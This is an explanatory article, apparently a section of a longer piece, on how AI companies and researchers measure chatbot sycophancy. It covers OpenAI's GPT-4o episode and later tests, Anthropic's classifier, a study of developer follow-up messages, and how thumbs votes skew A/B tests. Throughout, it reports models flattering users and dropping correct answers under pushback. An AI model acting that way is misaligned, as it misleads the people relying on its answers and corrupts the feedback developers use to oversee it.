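OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes. Researchers also disagree about how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, for example by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and argues against blaming preferences.

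### How companies test for flattery now

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

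PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era comes to an end", 2026) reports OpenAI's later measurements of sycophancy. In targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, compared with under 6% of GPT-5's. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the sycophancy as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

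OpenAI also began testing for harms that a satisfied user might not report. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and the company added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. In 2026, gentic.news reported that OpenAI had replayed 1.3 million real, anonymised conversations and had an unreleased model rewrite the next reply in each. Replaying conversations shows how a new model would respond to real prompts before any user sees it, but the people who wrote those prompts never rate the new replies.

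User feedback still helps OpenAI find mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) includes a test of factual errors on cases that users had flagged. A flag is useful because it points the company to a particular answer to check, even when the approval rate is high.

Anthropic has measured sycophancy with an automatic classifier, without asking users. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, the company says the classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, keep its position when challenged and give only deserved praise. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

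Using a classifier to judge flattery avoids the problem that people may enjoy it, but the judgement again doesn't come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for encouragement the night before an exam may want praise that the classifier labels excessive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the research and found that most tests of sycophancy involve no human judgement. Only one of the studies used crowdworkers to evaluate answers, and they rated the model's overall performance, not whether it seemed sycophantic.

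### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

Few users press the thumbs buttons, so some researchers look for signs of satisfaction in users' messages. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an AI assistant in their programming software over nine weeks. They treated each message after the first as feedback on the reply before it, so a message like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" was effectively a thumbs-down.

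A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, sorted the messages into five categories from extremely negative to extremely positive. At first it often misclassified pasted error messages as user anger, so the researchers had it extract what the developer had written and classify that part again.

| Source of feedback | Share of roughly 36,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% |
| Next message, negative | about 7% |
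| Next message, positive | about 1% |

The messages therefore gave a signal about 13 times as often as the buttons. Another 75% of turns were neutral, and the rest had no earlier reply to judge.

To check accuracy, two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, reading the messages before and after each one. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72. The model's label matched their final label for 75% of messages: 69% of positive ones, 75% of neutral ones and 85% of negative ones. On the 32 turns where a developer had also pressed a thumbs button and the message wasn't neutral, the button press and the message's label were significantly related.

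Accuracy on neutral messages matters most because there are so many of them. If the researchers confirmed 75% of the model's neutral labels, the mislabelled quarter would make up about 19% of all turns, and the method would have missed more than twice as many expressions of satisfaction or frustration as it found. Nam and colleagues present the method as a way to find conversations worth studying, not as a complete measure, and it suits that purpose.

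Frustrated users also have more reason to write, for example to explain what went wrong with their code, whereas a user whose code works may just close the window. But the private notes in *ThoughtTrace* showed that many dissatisfied users don't say they are dissatisfied.

Nam and colleagues tested whether the signal predicted continued use. Developers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15. Continued use also depends on many other things, such as whether the developer still has a task that suits the assistant.

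### What a vote leaves open

A prompt writer's vote records which answer they liked better at that moment, but not whether that answer did what they needed. Crossword players rated a model as more helpful even on a puzzle where it had left them with more wrong letters, and an Arena visitor who votes after one reply usually hasn't yet tried the recipe or run the code. DSArena partly addresses this by recording how each analysis ran, along with the votes and the voters' reasons, so researchers can see when people preferred a report whose analysis had gone wrong.

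Votes also come only from users who choose to give them, which can badly mislead a developer when few do. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of 100,000 answers, and press thumbs-up on 0.3% of those and thumbs-down on 3% of the rest. The developer receives 270 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, so most of the ratings are negative even though users were satisfied with most of the answers.

A developer could still compare models if this bias were the same for each, but a model can change who votes. If a warmer tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up, without satisfying anyone new, the share of positive ratings rises from 47% to 64%, and an A/B test on that share would favour the warmer model.

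It is harder to measure whether prompt writers would still endorse an answer later. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction addresses this, but how often people return is a poor measure of that satisfaction, since they may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. Asking the same people again once they know how things turned out would give more direct evidence. For example, someone with high blood pressure who gave a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about coffee might rate it differently after a month of readings.
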